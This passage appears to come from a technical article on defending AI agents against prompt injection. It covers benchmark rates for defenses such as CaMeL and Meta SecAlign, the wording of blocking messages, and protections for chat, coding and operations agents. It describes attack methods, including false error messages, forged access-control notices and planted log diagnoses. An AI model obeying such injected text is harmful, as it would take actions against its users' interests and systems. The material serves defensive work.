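| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Writes a fixed program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
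| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The defenses that blocked nearly all the attacks also kept the agent from completing most of its tasks. CaMeL and Tool Filter set which actions were allowed before the agent learned what the task required. ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones. A better model didn't solve this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defense and none with ProtectAI.

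Meta SecAlign had the best balance, although the adaptive attacks described above defeated it. Without any attack, it completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. Resistance to attacks can't explain that difference, so some of its advantage must come from something else.

The benchmark may exaggerate how much defenses hinder agents in practice. The agents often stopped to ask the user about steps such as one-time passwords, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking for confirmation. In a real application, asking would often be the right choice. Some of the helpful instructions also need care. For example, the GitHub conflict message lists overwriting the existing version as an alternative, which could destroy a colleague's work.

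Newer models were much harder to attack, even without added defenses. The standard attack in AgentDyn succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 5.0% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. Attacks written for the benchmark's own scenarios raised these rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%. Li and colleagues think the newer models were probably trained on the standard attack, and describe existing attacks as weak against such models. The low rates are encouraging, but they don't show how the models would respond to an attacker who kept refining a false error.

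### What to tell an agent after blocking it

When a policy check blocks an action, the agent receives a new error message, and the wording of that message matters for the same reasons as the wording of any other error. If the application ends the task instead, an attacker can stop the agent from working by planting text that triggers the check.

Ying and colleagues found that when AgentVisor only blocked bad calls, the agent completed 13% of its tasks under indirect attack. When AgentVisor also explained the problem and let the agent try once more, the agent completed 67%. Second and third corrections added less than two percentage points and took much longer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with AgentSentry on a set of office tasks. The agent completed 55% of the tasks when AgentSentry only blocked attacks, and 92% when the agent could continue with cleaned text.

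AgentVisor's message has five fields: the check that failed, the rule the call broke, the reason, the limits on the next attempt, and the part of the user's goal that the agent may still pursue. If an agent tried to forward an email it was asked to summarize, the message would rule out forwarding and tell the agent to continue with the summary.

The earlier experiments on recovery suggest that the message should also tell the agent whether trying again could work, and should recommend only steps the agent can take. If only the user can approve the action, the message should tell the agent to ask the user.

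The check shouldn't quote the text that caused the problem, or it will pass the attacker's words back to the agent. It also needs a channel that tools can't write to. Nasr and colleagues describe a successful attack that imitated a notice from an access-control system, and an agent that follows genuine notices may also follow a good copy. Outsiders should receive only a generic reply, as with other errors.

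### Matching the protection to the agent

A chat assistant with connectors to services such as email, calendars and support tickets seldom needs raw error text. Most of its failures fit the codes and typed fields described earlier, and a quarantined model can read the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because outside text rarely needs to change which actions it takes. The AgentDyn results suggest that it loses more on tasks with logins and one-time passwords, so the plan should allow a few known repairs. For anything else, the assistant can ask the user, who is usually present. Information-flow labels are especially useful here because the same assistant may read a stranger's email and have access to private documents.

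A coding agent has to read compiler output and stack traces in full, and asking its user to approve every command would defeat its purpose. The best protection is probably a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no passwords and has little or no internet access. The agent can then act on a false error without exposing much. It should still need approval to publish code, install software from a new source or use a real account. Gemini CLI and Codex, which resisted Patel and Pai's false errors, already ask before running risky commands.

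The developer can also label errors by origin. Output from a compiler running on the team's own code deserves more trust than a crash report that anyone could have submitted to Sentry, though it isn't completely safe either, because the compiler may quote code from a downloaded package. Someone still has to review the finished code before it runs outside the sandbox, since sandboxing the agent doesn't make the code it writes safe.

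An operations agent, which diagnoses and repairs systems, is the hardest to protect because it needs detailed logs that outsiders can write to and its repairs affect live systems. AIOpsShield covers only familiar log entries, and detectors missed most of the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted. Checking whether an action serves the user's request may not help either, because the user asked the agent to fix the fault and the attacker's repair appears to do that.

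The company therefore needs rules about the repairs themselves. It can give the agent read-only access for investigating and a fixed list of repairs to choose from. It can also limit the agent to approved software sources and versions and prevent it from weakening security settings. The agent could restart a failed service automatically, with a limit on how often. For larger changes, an engineer should check the diagnosis against evidence that outsiders can't add to or change, since the agent's report may repeat the attacker's explanation. This will slow some repairs during an outage, when the company most wants the agent to act quickly.
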